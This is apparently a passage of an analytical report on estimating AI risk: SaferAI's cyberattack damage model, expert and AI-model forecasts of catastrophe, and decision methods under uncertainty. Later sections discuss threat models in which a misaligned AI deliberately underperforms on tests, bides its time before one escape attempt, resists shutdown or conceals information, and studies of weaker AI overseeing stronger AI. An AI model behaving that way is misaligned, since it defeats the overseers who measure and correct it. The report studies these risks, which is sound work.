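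Nobody repeated it for the other eight scenarios because of the cost. Claude Sonnet 4.5 supplied the estimates for those eight while playing five invented experts, and one human expert looked through the results for implausible values.

### How the ranges combine

An invented example with three factors shows how multiplying estimates affects uncertainty. Suppose experts expect 100 to 900 attacks a year, with 1% to 9% succeeding and each successful attack costing $1 million to $9 million. Each range has a 90% chance of containing the true value. The middle values are 300 attacks, 3% and $3 million, and each is as likely to be too high by a given factor as too low by that factor.

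Multiplying the middle values gives $27 million a year. Multiplying the three lowest gives $1 million, and the three highest $729 million. But if the factors are independent, all three will exceed the top of their ranges only once in 8,000 times. To find a more realistic range, the analyst runs a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a random value for each factor, multiplies the three and repeats this many thousands of times.

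| How the three factors vary | 5% chance of less than | Middle value | Average | 5% chance of more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | $4 million | $27 million | $53 million | $181 million |
| Partly together (correlation of 0.5) | $2 million | $27 million | $103 million | $398 million |
| Completely together | $1 million | $27 million | $201 million | $729 million |

When the factors are independent, a few very bad draws pull the average up to twice the median. The simulation also provides information that a single figure can't, such as a roughly 13% chance that annual damage exceeds $100 million.

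The other rows show how much the expected harm depends on assuming that the factors are independent. If better AI makes attacks more frequent, more successful and more damaging at the same time, the expected harm can be almost four times as high, even with the same expert estimates.

SaferAI's model accounts for some of the connections between factors. Each run of the simulation uses one expert's estimates for every factor, so a pessimist's high estimates stay together. Conditioning every estimate on the same test scores also captures some of the connection between steps. But Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they left out other connections, such as the likelihood that more criminals will try an attack once it succeeds more often.

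### What the model found

The table gives results for the extortion scenario, based on the simulated experts' estimates. The first three rows assume the best AI of autumn 2025. The last row assumes an AI that can solve tasks close to the hardest in both tests.

| Extortion of small companies | 5th percentile | Most likely | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 4 | 12 | 58 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 71 | 215 | 588 |
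| Total annual damage, 2025 AI | $9 million | $103 million | $1.7 billion |
| Total annual damage, stronger AI | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

The top of the range for 2025 AI is about 200 times the bottom. The most likely figure isn't comparable to the $102 million baseline, though the two are close, because the baseline comes from one multiplication and the most likely figure is the peak of a simulated distribution. When Murray and colleagues compared averages, the best AI of 2025 increased expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in fraud by lone amateurs. The stronger AI increased it further.

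Even the 200-fold range leaves out a large disagreement between the human and simulated experts. The human experts, who studied only this scenario, expected AI to increase the damage far more than the simulated experts did, and the gap could exceed a factor of ten. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of gangs, were up to 70% lower. The human experts also became less certain as they considered more capable AI, while the simulated experts' uncertainty showed no clear pattern.

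In two scenarios, espionage by a leading state and extortion of large companies, the model implies that 2025 AI would reduce the damage. The simulated experts argued that unreliable tools might hinder attackers. But they also gave narrower ranges than the baseline had, which can lower an average by itself. In the invented example, someone who gave the middle values with no ranges would cut the expected harm from $53 million to $27 million without being any more optimistic. Part of the apparent reduction in damage may therefore come from overconfidence.

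The model may be more useful for finding where AI helps an attacker than for predicting total damage, and SaferAI advises against basing decisions on its dollar figures without further validation. *Quantitative AI risk assessment* reports that some steps remain major obstacles for attackers no matter how capable their AI is, while others change in importance. Getting into the victim's systems is the second-biggest obstacle both without AI and with 2025 AI, but it matters less with stronger AI. A company that relies mainly on keeping attackers out may therefore need other defences as AI improves. In the model, risk rose much more steeply with BountyBench scores than with Cybench scores, probably because the BountyBench tasks are harder and closer to real attacks.

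### Disasters missing from the list

Nine scenarios can't cover every kind of cyberattack, and SaferAI deliberately chose ones with historical precedents. Jackson and colleagues report that incomplete coverage was one of the main concerns at a workshop of 22 experts. They suggest that many current methods may produce only a lower bound on total risk. Several of them, including Murray, work at SaferAI, so some of the criticism applies to their own work. A lower bound can't show that a model is safe enough to release, though it can still help a developer compare two safeguards.

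SaferAI's figures may not be a lower bound for the attacks it modelled. The researchers assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI and that defenders don't improve, both of which push the estimates up. Leaving out connections between factors probably pushes them down, as do the experts' ranges, which describe uncertainty about the average loss rather than how much losses vary between attacks. If losses have a fat tail, most of the expected harm may come from rare attacks that the experts hardly considered. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling such attacks separately.

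Wisakanto and colleagues try to cover more of the possible harms in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025). As Jackson and colleagues describe it, an assessor goes systematically through a system's capabilities, its knowledge, what it has access to and the areas of life it could affect. The assessor then traces paths from these features to harms, and backwards from harms to features. The likelihood of a harmful scenario is

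P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

The assessor places likelihood and severity in broad bands, which can each span a factor of ten or more. Suppose a dangerous capability has a 90% chance of existing, a 10% chance of misuse if it exists and a 1% chance of causing harm if misused. The product is 9 in 10,000, which the assessor might report as "between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000". The band reflects the uncertainty in the three rough guesses better than the exact product does. But a safeguard that halved the risk would leave it in the same band, so the method is less useful for choosing between safeguards. Murray and colleagues also find that the method produces a potentially overwhelming number of scenarios.

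*Dark Speculation* (2025), by Carpenter and colleagues, addresses disasters that analysts haven't imagined. It warns against inferring future dangers only from past experience, which it calls the Lucretius problem. It proposes that one group write detailed stories of possible AI catastrophes, including what causes them and what might stop them. Insurance underwriters, who decide what an insurer should charge for a risk, would then estimate how often each disaster would happen and how much it would cost.

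The mathematics is similar to that used for hurricanes and earthquakes. Disasters arrive at random times, and each causes a loss of random size. The expected annual loss is

(frequency × average loss) for each kind of disaster, added together

Suppose underwriters expect one kind of AI accident every 20 years, costing $2 billion, and another every 500 years, costing $200 billion. The first adds $100 million to the expected annual loss and the second adds $400 million. If nobody had written a scenario for the second accident, the estimate would have missed 80% of the expected loss. The underwriters would be unlikely to learn of the mistake from experience soon, because there is a 98% chance that the second accident won't happen in a given decade.

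Carpenter and colleagues want the writers and the underwriters to work independently. That seems wise, because people who have just invented a vivid disaster may overestimate its likelihood. The researchers don't expect the process to predict the future, and its purpose isn't to sell insurance.

Underwriters are practised at estimating how often a described disaster will happen and what it will cost, but they have long records of losses for hurricanes and would have to guess too for an unprecedented AI disaster. If no insurer ever sells the policy, they also lose no money by guessing badly. Selling it would give them a reason to be careful, but the price would be a poor measure of probability because insurers charge extra for risks they don't understand. The stories may be more valuable than the estimates, since someone has to think of a disaster before anyone can estimate its probability.

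### Attackers and defenders who adapt

Criminals change their plans when an attack becomes profitable, and companies change theirs when they are losing money, whereas a pump doesn't react when another pump fails. In the comments on *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a critic called Fabien argues that the reactions of criminals and companies could matter more than anything in SaferAI's formula. The number of attacks might rise sharply once they pay well, or damage might level off as victims improve their defences and the easiest targets run out.

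Fabien would rather show experts a new AI model and ask directly how much damage it will do. The experts could then allow for such reactions themselves. Fabien thinks multiplying many narrow estimates adds little, because the most important thing is to check whether anyone has left out a consideration that could completely change the answer.

The modellers reply that experts find narrow questions easier. They cite a textbook on eliciting probabilities, which refers to studies from 1988 to 1996 that support breaking a question into parts, but they concede that the studies may not apply to this kind of model. They also worry that experts who answer one broad question may each have a different scenario in mind. Adding the missing connections between factors would mean asking experts for more numbers, and bad estimates could do more harm than good. Jackson and colleagues note that the number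 of pairs that might be connected rises from ten with five factors to 45 with ten factors.

The modellers also say that experts agree more easily on narrow questions. Fabien considers this a bad reason to prefer such questions. If experts agree about every step but not about the total, they must disagree about how the steps combine, and the organisers have settled that question for them by choosing the formula.

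Fabien seems right that the formula can hide disagreement, but a single overall guess hides more because nobody can see how it was reached. SaferAI could ask the same experts for both kinds of estimate and compare each with later losses. The modellers agree that a comparison would be interesting, though nobody has tested the model against real incidents. Testing it would be difficult because victims often hide attacks and sources disagree about the damage. AI and crime are also changing quickly, so it is hard to tell how much of any increase AI has caused.

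### Thin evidence and exact figures

Nine people are a small sample, and not all of their answers were careful. One expert estimated that a factor would be a third of its value without AI, apparently having overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. Murray and colleagues expected experts who disagreed with the group to give wider ranges, since disagreement is a reason for doubt. Some did, but others hardly adjusted their ranges. A simulation can combine such answers 100,000 times, which makes the arithmetic more exact but doesn't correct errors in the answers.

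Simulated experts are cheaper, but their agreement may reflect a lack of variety rather than good evidence. All five of Claude's simulated experts came from one model, and they agreed with one another more than the humans did. They also sometimes predicted less damage from an AI that could solve harder tasks. Jackson and colleagues describe using language models to estimate the danger of language models as circular, particularly if future models detect that they are taking part in an assessment.

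Converting test results into a level of ability adds further error. The best system that SaferAI found on BountyBench had solved five of the 47 tasks, which ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st from easiest to hardest. SaferAI's scale assumes that an AI solves every task up to some difficulty and none beyond it. To place the system on this scale, the researchers added the five ranks to get 113, then added up the ranks from the easiest task and stopped at the 14th, because including the 15th would have taken the total above 113. The experts' answers therefore describe an AI that can solve the 14 easiest tasks, but the real system had solved only two of those, along with three much harder ones.

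The inputs also age quickly. That system was already out of date when SaferAI used it, because the public ranking hadn't been updated with newer models. Less than a year later, OpenAI could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra. Fabien doubts that scores on these two tests are very informative about the likely effects of a model as capable as Mythos Preview. The modellers say that relying on two tests is probably the main limitation of their current approach. They are working on adding more realistic exercises, records of how models behave and reports of real incidents.

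Murray and colleagues point out that if an AI model deliberately does badly on tests, or the testers fail to bring out its full ability, every estimate based on its scores will be too low at the same time. They expect the chance of such a failure to outweigh every other number in the probability model once analysts include it. For now, they assume that the test results are accurate.

Jackson and colleagues suggest building several models with different assumptions and comparing them. Two models' estimates of annual damage might differ tenfold, but both might show that the same one of three safeguards would reduce it most. A defender could then choose that safeguard without knowing the total damage. The matching result would be less reassuring if both models relied on the same experts or test scores. A regulator deciding whether damage will stay under a fixed limit would still need the total.

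### When the danger is loss of control

The method has a weaker basis when the AI itself is the danger. In a misuse scenario, an analyst can start with what criminals do without AI and estimate how much AI helps them. There is no such baseline for an AI escaping human control, because that can't happen without AI. The analyst has to base every number on judgement about something that hasn't happened.

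SaferAI divides cyberattacks into stages using a catalogue that security specialists compiled from real attacks, but Jackson and colleagues know of no equivalent for loss of control. The first two factors in the formula are also hard to interpret in that case. A gang has a fairly steady number of members, hours and targets, whereas an AI might run as thousands of copies. If it understood that one failed attempt would expose it, it might make no attempts for years and then a single one that worked. Multiplying a yearly number of attempts by an average success rate would describe that behaviour badly.

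A misaligned model could also deliberately score lower on tests, and if analysts used a similar model as a simulated expert, that model's risk estimates could be biased low too.

In 2025 Murray and colleagues expected the method to work for loss of control as well, because such scenarios also have an actor, a sequence of steps and a measurable harm. But in the later discussion of *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, SaferAI's modellers said that for loss of control they were taking "a very different approach that is more qualitative in nature". Experts convened by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) similarly recommended systematic qualitative modelling where quantification fails. An analyst can still write out how a model might get out of a laboratory and ask which safeguard would stop it at each point.

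Touzet and colleagues compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that all five combine probability estimates with firm guarantees against unacceptable events. Engineers can give such guarantees when they understand how a system works from its design. AI developers can't yet do this for their models, so Touzet and colleagues call for research into provably safe AI systems.

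## Forecasts of AI catastrophe by developers, experts and AI models

SaferAI's modellers chose not to quantify the risk of loss of control. Many developers and researchers do give a number, often called p(doom), short for the probability of doom. Their figures range from well below 1% to 99.99%, partly because these people are answering different questions.

### The published numbers

Dario Amodei gave the best-known figure in September 2025, when an interviewer asked for his p(doom). Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) reports that he said he hated the term but saw a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly". TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* (2025) adds that he was more focused on the 75% chance that they would go "really, really well". The two chances add up to 100%, which excludes a mixed outcome, so the 25% looks more like a rough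 impression than a calculation.

A year later Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026) reported that he put the chance above 10% within the next decade. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, spoke of a "high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto. The remark, reported by Forbes Australia, included no numerical probability.

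*Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) collects several more forecasts. The safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has put the chance of doom at 99.99%, and Elon Musk has put it at about 20%. Yann LeCun, a prominent sceptic, considers doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer, said 10% to 20%, but added that anybody who gives such a number is "really just making a wild guess".

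The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting surveys and tournaments, specifies the event and the date before asking for a probability. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) defines a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) compares its expert panel's answers with those of four AI models.

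| Source | Event | By when | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, September 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | No date | 25% |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | AI kills all humans | Within a decade | More than 10% |
| Christiano, November 2026 | AI takeover | Within three years | "High risk" |
| Expert panel, May–June 2026 | AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of people | 2030 | 0.3% |
| Expert panel, May–June 2026 | The same | 2050 | 2% |
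| AI models, September 2026 | AI causes a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of people | 2030 | 0.47% |
| AI models, September 2026 | The same | 2050 | 6% |

### Different definitions and different beliefs

The panel's answers show how much the definition of catastrophe can matter. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The same panel's figure for a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity was 2%. Scribner reports a survey in which experts put the chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities between 2025 and 2030 at 21.5%, where a loss of $100 billion was enough to count as catastrophic.

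It is unclear whether Amodei's 25% conflicts with the panel's 2%. The institute describes his figure as the chance of human extinction within a few decades, but his words could also cover a lasting dictatorship or an economic collapse. If he thought mass death had a 2% chance and other disasters 23%, he would agree with the panel. The takeover Christiano describes might also leave most people alive. The word "high" could mean 10% to one listener and 60% to another.

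Hubinger and the panel disagree, even though they answered different questions. An event that kills everyone also kills more than 10% of people, so Hubinger should give the panel's event at least as high a probability as the one he forecast, unless he expects the deaths to take many years. If the panel's risk is spread evenly between 2030 and 2050, its forecast for Hubinger's decade is about 0.8%. Hubinger's forecast for a worse event is more than 12 times higher.

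Different expectations about the speed of progress could explain some of that gap. The median expert gives a 1% chance of catastrophe by 2050 if AI progresses slowly and a 5% chance if it progresses rapidly. But even if that expert were certain of rapid progress, their estimate would be half of Hubinger's, for a period more than twice as long.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project in which 22 participants who disagreed about AI risk considered the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100. The "concerned" group put it at 20% and the sceptics at 0.12%. According to Lohn (2026) in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, the concerned group was swayed by the precedent of more intelligent species driving less intelligent ones extinct, while the sceptics thought that sweeping changes tend to be slow and had less faith in theoretical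 arguments with many steps.

### How the institute gathers its forecasts

The expert figures come from a panel described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). Every month the institute surveys computer scientists, economists and other specialists, along with members of the public and "superforecasters", people whose past predictions have been unusually accurate. Participants give probabilities and explain them in writing.

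The institute reports the median, so a single answer of 99.99% hardly changes the result. The median can also hide the views of a large minority. If 51 experts say 2% and 49 say 20%, the median is 2% but the average is almost 11%. Someone calculating expected harm would normally want the average.

Forecasters can't be rewarded after the fact for correctly predicting human extinction. In a 2022 tournament with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, the institute addressed this partly through reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say. This gives participants a reason to take the question seriously, but the consensus they are trying to predict may be wrong. Hadshar, who wrote about the tournament with the institute, describes four stages of forecasting and discussion. Discussion produced little consensus. The median superforecaster ended with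 a 0.38% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and the median AI expert with about 3%.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), launched in September, replaces the human panel with AI models. It uses the four models with the highest scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index, with only one from each model family. At launch these were GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5. Each model searches the web and submits probabilities with a short explanation and its main sources. The institute takes the unweighted median and repeats the exercise every week.

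AIRO's first forecasts put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.01% within a year and 12.3% by 2100. For 2050, the individual models' estimates ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). Each model also estimated the risk if AI improved faster than forecast over the next six months, with the best score on Epoch AI's index reaching the 75th percentile of that model's forecast. Under this assumption, the estimate for 2030 was 1.42 times as high, at about 0.7%.

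The models' figure for 2050 was three times the human experts' figure, but the experts answered before the attack on Hugging Face and the models answered after it. The models' agreement is also weaker evidence than agreement among four independent forecasters, because the models come from only two companies, probably learned from much of the same text and can find the same published estimates on the web. The forecasts can also change quickly. AIRO's figure for 2050 was 6% at launch, while Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, quotes a figure of less than 5%.

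### Accuracy on common events

The main evidence for trusting AIRO comes from ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's test of how well AI systems predict outcomes such as economic statistics and the answers to prediction-market questions. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several systems are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. One, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecaster median on market questions.

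*Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasts, objects that the institute last collected the human predictions for this comparison in July 2024, from people working largely alone. The institute covers the time since then with a statistical extrapolation, which it acknowledges gets less reliable with time.

Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, argues that a system could do well on ForecastBench's market questions by staying close to the current market price, which the benchmark provides. That price is already a good forecast, and none of the 527 forecasters tested by August clearly beat it once Dominus allowed for the number of tests. The problem matters more for catastrophes, since human extinction has no useful market price because a winning bet would never pay out.

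Suppose one forecaster gives a 0.3% chance of catastrophe by 2030 and another gives 3%. If no catastrophe happens by then, the evidence favours the first forecaster by only 1.03 to 1, because the first gave that outcome a probability of 99.7% and the second 97%. It would take about 100 independent periods without a catastrophe to cast doubt on the 3% estimate, since a 3% risk in each period would leave about a 5% chance of avoiding catastrophe in all of them. There is only one world to observe, and nobody would be left to check the forecasts after an extinction.

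Such differences also have little effect on scores under ordinary scoring rules. The Brier score, a common one, is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. If the true chance is 0.3%, forecasting 3% worsens the score by an average of 0.0007 compared with a perfect forecast. Forecasting 60% when the true chance is 70% worsens it by 0.01, about 14 times as much. A forecaster can therefore top a leaderboard while being wrong by a factor of ten about every rare event. Hadshar acknowledges that there is little evidence that anyone forecasts unprecedented or distant events accurately.

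AIRO also forecasts harms involving far fewer deaths or much less damage. Harford considers this an advantage because people can observe such losses and may learn something from them about larger ones. Within a few years, the institute could at least find out how well the models predicted moderate AI accidents. Estimating the risk of an event that kills a tenth of humanity would still depend on the shape of the distribution's tail, which is hard to infer from a record of small losses.

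*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports two further weaknesses. About a year earlier, the institute had found AI models significantly worse at conditional questions, such as how a policy would change the chance of some event. Forecasters have also repeatedly underestimated AI progress. In the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of mathematical problems, that year. AI solved one that November. If experts underestimate progress, their estimates of catastrophe are probably too low, because they consider rapid progress more dangerous. Assuming progress is either slow or rapid, raising the chance of rapid progress from 20% to 80% would raise the panel's figure for 2050 from 1.8% to 4.2%.

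### Can developers calculate a Compton constant?

Tegmark and his students at MIT want developers to calculate the Compton constant, the probability of losing control of a superintelligence, before they build one. Tegmark hoped that a figure calculated by several companies would create the political will for global safety rules.

In its simplest form, the calculation has two factors:

P(loss of control) = P(the AI tries to escape control) × P(oversight fails, if it tries)

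Tegmark and the students studied the second factor with games in which a weaker AI oversees a stronger one. They measured the difference in strength with Elo ratings. In chess, a player rated 400 points higher is expected to take about ten points out of eleven. At that gap, they estimated that oversight would succeed 52% of the time in a debate game, but only 9% to 14% of the time in games about hidden roles, sabotaged code and a simulated war. The chance of failure is therefore between 48% and 91%, depending on which game is most like overseeing a superintelligence.

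Nobody knows which one that is, or how large the gap would be. There is even less evidence for the first factor. In tests, present models attack outsiders at rates from zero to 60%, and a superintelligence would be trained differently. If the chance that it tries to escape could be anything from 1% to 100%, the product runs from about 0.5% to 91%. A company could already report a Compton constant, but its choice of inputs would determine the answer. Requiring the calculation might still be worthwhile, because each company would have to publish its inputs and critics could challenge them.

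More detailed models have the same difficulty. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* turns an argument by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith into a calculator with six probabilities. The user estimates, for instance, how likely it is that people will be able to build AI that plans strategically, that they will deploy misaligned versions, and that humanity will fail to stop them. Multiplying the estimates from a group of reviewers gave a median probability of 9.15% for an existential catastrophe by about 2070, the default date. The article's own example used more optimistic inputs and gave 0.37%.

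Those results differ by a factor of 25, but the disagreement about each step can be much smaller. Six steps with a probability of 67% each give a combined probability of about 9%, while six at 39% give about 0.4%. Two people who disagree only moderately about each step might therefore end up in opposite political camps.

### Should policy depend on these numbers?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that these probabilities have no adequate foundation. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, and an astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path from physics. Forecasters of extinction by AI have neither a suitable reference class nor a theory, so they have to rely on personal judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor think governments need a better justification than that before restricting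 what people may do. They also point out that a forecaster's record on ordinary questions can't establish their skill on questions like this. They don't reject all forecasting, and Narayanan is an author of the report on the institute's expert panel.

Harford objects that even an accurate number may not help. He recounts how planners at a mainframe manufacturer forecast the world's demand for computing power but gave little thought to whether people would get it from mainframes or from laptops and game consoles, so a correct total would not have saved their strategy. Similarly, a p(doom) of 10% does not indicate whether to worry first about a bioweapon or a model that escapes.

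One reply is that a government that permits a technology is acting as though the risk is tolerable, whether or not it says so. Writing down a number lets other people question that judgement. Another reply is that even the lowest estimates justify considerable effort. With 8.2 billion people in the world, a 0.3% chance of losing a tenth of them is an expected loss of about 2.5 million lives. A government that accepted the panel's figure would have reason to pay for testing and monitoring without waiting for the experts to agree with Hubinger.

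The second reply is weaker than it seems, because if multiplying a huge loss by an unsupported probability could settle policy, anyone could win an argument by inventing a terrible enough disaster. The reply works best for measures that require little sacrifice and would be useful under many assumptions. For measures that require a large one, such as halting development for a decade, the difference between a probability of 0.3% and one of 10% matters, and Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts carry more weight.

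### Lohn's alternative to a single probability

Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, would still ask experts for a probability, but would also ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. The two answers need not add up to one, and the remainder represents ignorance.

Lohn illustrates this with a six-sided die. You have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. Belief in a star, meaning the strength of the evidence for it, is 1/6. Its Plausibility, meaning everything the evidence doesn't rule out, is 4/6, because the three hidden sides might also have stars. A reasonable estimate of the probability is 1/3, the share of stars among the sides you have seen.

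For a catastrophe, let C be the certainty that it will happen, N the certainty that it won't and I the ignorance, with all three adding up to one. Then

Belief = C

Plausibility = C + I

probability = C / (C + N)

A p(doom) of 25% can describe very different states of knowledge. With C = 0.25, N = 0.75 and I = 0, the expert knows everything that can be known, and the remaining uncertainty is due to chance. With C = 0.001, N = 0.003 and I = 0.996, the expert knows almost nothing, and the little evidence available points against catastrophe by three to one. Lohn shows that the concerned and sceptical groups could have the same Belief in catastrophe and disagree only about the evidence against it and how much remains unknown.

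The treatment of ignorance becomes especially important when an analyst combines experts. Suppose two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe.

| What the rest of each expert's answer means | Combined Belief | Combined Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | 32% | 100% |
| Certainty that it won't happen, with conflict rescaled away (Dempster's rule) | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Certainty that it won't happen, with conflict counted as ignorance (Yager's rule) | 3% | 32% |

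In the first row, the experts have two independent reasons to expect catastrophe and none to doubt it, so Belief rises above either expert's figure. In the second row, each expert also supplies strong evidence against catastrophe, so Belief falls. An analyst who had only the 15% and 20% figures couldn't tell which result to use.

Lohn acknowledges that the methods can produce strange results and experts would still have to quantify something unknowable. The probability formula assumes that the missing evidence would split the same way as the known evidence. If an analyst split the ignorance equally instead, the second expert's 25% would become almost 50%. Because little evidence rules out an unprecedented disaster, its Plausibility will often be close to 100%, which is alarming but doesn't help anyone choose between policies. The extra questions are most useful for finding out why experts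 disagree.

### Choosing without an agreed probability

Robust decision-making, which analysts at RAND developed for long-term planning, starts from the available choices instead. The analyst tests each choice in many possible futures, looks for conditions in which it fails badly, and revises it. The aim is to find a plan that does tolerably well in most of those futures, even if it is the best in few of them.

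One simple way to compare plans is by regret, the difference between what a choice achieves in a given future and what the best choice would have achieved there. In this invented example, a society chooses how to introduce a powerful AI. The values are in arbitrary units, and the probabilities of failure are 2%, 6% and 25%, to match the spread of the published forecasts.

| Choice | Value if the AI stays under control | Value if control fails | Expected value at 2% | At 6% | At 25% | Largest regret |
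|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release at full speed | 100 | −500 | 88 | 64 | −50 | 500 |
| Release in stages | 80 | −50 | 77 | 72 | 48 | 50 |
| Don't release | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

If the chance of failure is 2%, full speed has the highest expected value. Full speed and release in stages have equal expected value when the chance is about 4.3%, so someone who maximises expected value would need to know whether the panel's 2% or AIRO's 6% was closer to the truth. Someone who wanted a robust plan could choose release in stages without settling that, because it has the smallest possible regret and is never far behind the best option at any of the three probabilities.

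This depends on staged release limiting the damage to 50. If a failure would kill everyone however slowly the developers proceeded, both kinds of release would risk an enormous loss, and not releasing would have the smallest regret. Robust methods reduce the need for a reliable probability, but someone still has to judge which disasters are possible and what each precaution would prevent.

### What the forecasts change at Anthropic

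Anthropic has published no rule that ties its decisions to a p(doom). Its capability thresholds depend on what models can do, and in its risk reports it rates the systems it has now. Hubinger's forecast doesn't necessarily contradict the company's rating of "low", since he was considering ten years of future AI. But a 10% risk spread evenly over a decade is about 1% a year, which few people would call low.

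Anthropic's share prospectus came closest to an official statement. The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026) reports that the company warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and of models that might resist shutdown or conceal information. Anthropic also said that its models' awareness of being evaluated significantly limited its ability to assess their safety. About 80 of the prospectus's 261 main pages covered risk factors, compared with 48 on the business. Companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is weak evidence of how likely a catastrophe is, but it does show that Anthropic considered the danger serious enough to disclose to investors.

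Anthropic also gave commercial reasons for continuing. New models drive its revenue, and it said that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases was inherent to staying at the frontier. It told investors that it had to divide limited funds between computing, staff and safety, and that the returns on safety spending were unclear. In a sample week in July, about 6% of its research computing went to safety. In September Amodei said "We need to slow down", as CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026) reported. Anthropic released a new version of Opus ten days after he published an essay calling for the industry to pace itself.

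Anthropic has long offered another reason to continue, which is that other companies would build powerful AI anyway and it is better to have a cautious developer among the leaders. On that view, the decision depends on how Anthropic's participation changes the risk, not on the total risk. If the chance of catastrophe is 10% without the company and 9% with it, the company does good by taking part. If its competition speeds up everyone else and raises the chance to 11%, it does harm. Neither Amodei's 25% nor Hubinger's 10% is an estimate of that change, so neither can justify the decision to continue.

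### Is any such gamble acceptable?

Some people think a developer who believes its work has a 10% chance of killing everyone has no right to proceed, whatever the benefits. Those who would die haven't consented and can't opt out, and nobody could compensate them. Scribner reports that Jacob Coxon, a former colleague of Hubinger's, wrote, "No other human activity poses this level of danger". *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

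Other industries work to far stricter limits. The nuclear limit is one damaged core in 10,000 years of reactor operation. That is roughly a hundredth of the yearly risk implied by Hubinger's figure, even though a damaged core would leave nearly everyone alive. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* notes that many risk frameworks treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable".

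An absolute ban on risking ruin is hard to apply, because almost nothing has a probability of exactly zero and refusing to act is also dangerous. AIRO puts the chance of a global catastrophe by 2050 at 8.5%, which includes catastrophes unrelated to AI. Advanced AI might help prevent a pandemic, and it might cure diseases that kill people every year.

But delaying a technology is different from giving it up. If advanced AI would save 10 million lives a year, a year's delay would lead to that many deaths, or 0.12% of the world's population. The delay would be worth it if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.12 percentage points, even counting only people alive today. Someone who also counted future generations would accept it for a much smaller reduction. If Hubinger's figure is right, a year's delay would need to remove only about an eightieth of the risk.

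Whether waiting a year would achieve that depends on what people did with the time. The institute has begun to ask AIRO's models how particular policies would change the chance of catastrophe, but Alexander reports that AI models have not yet been shown to be good at such conditional forecasts.
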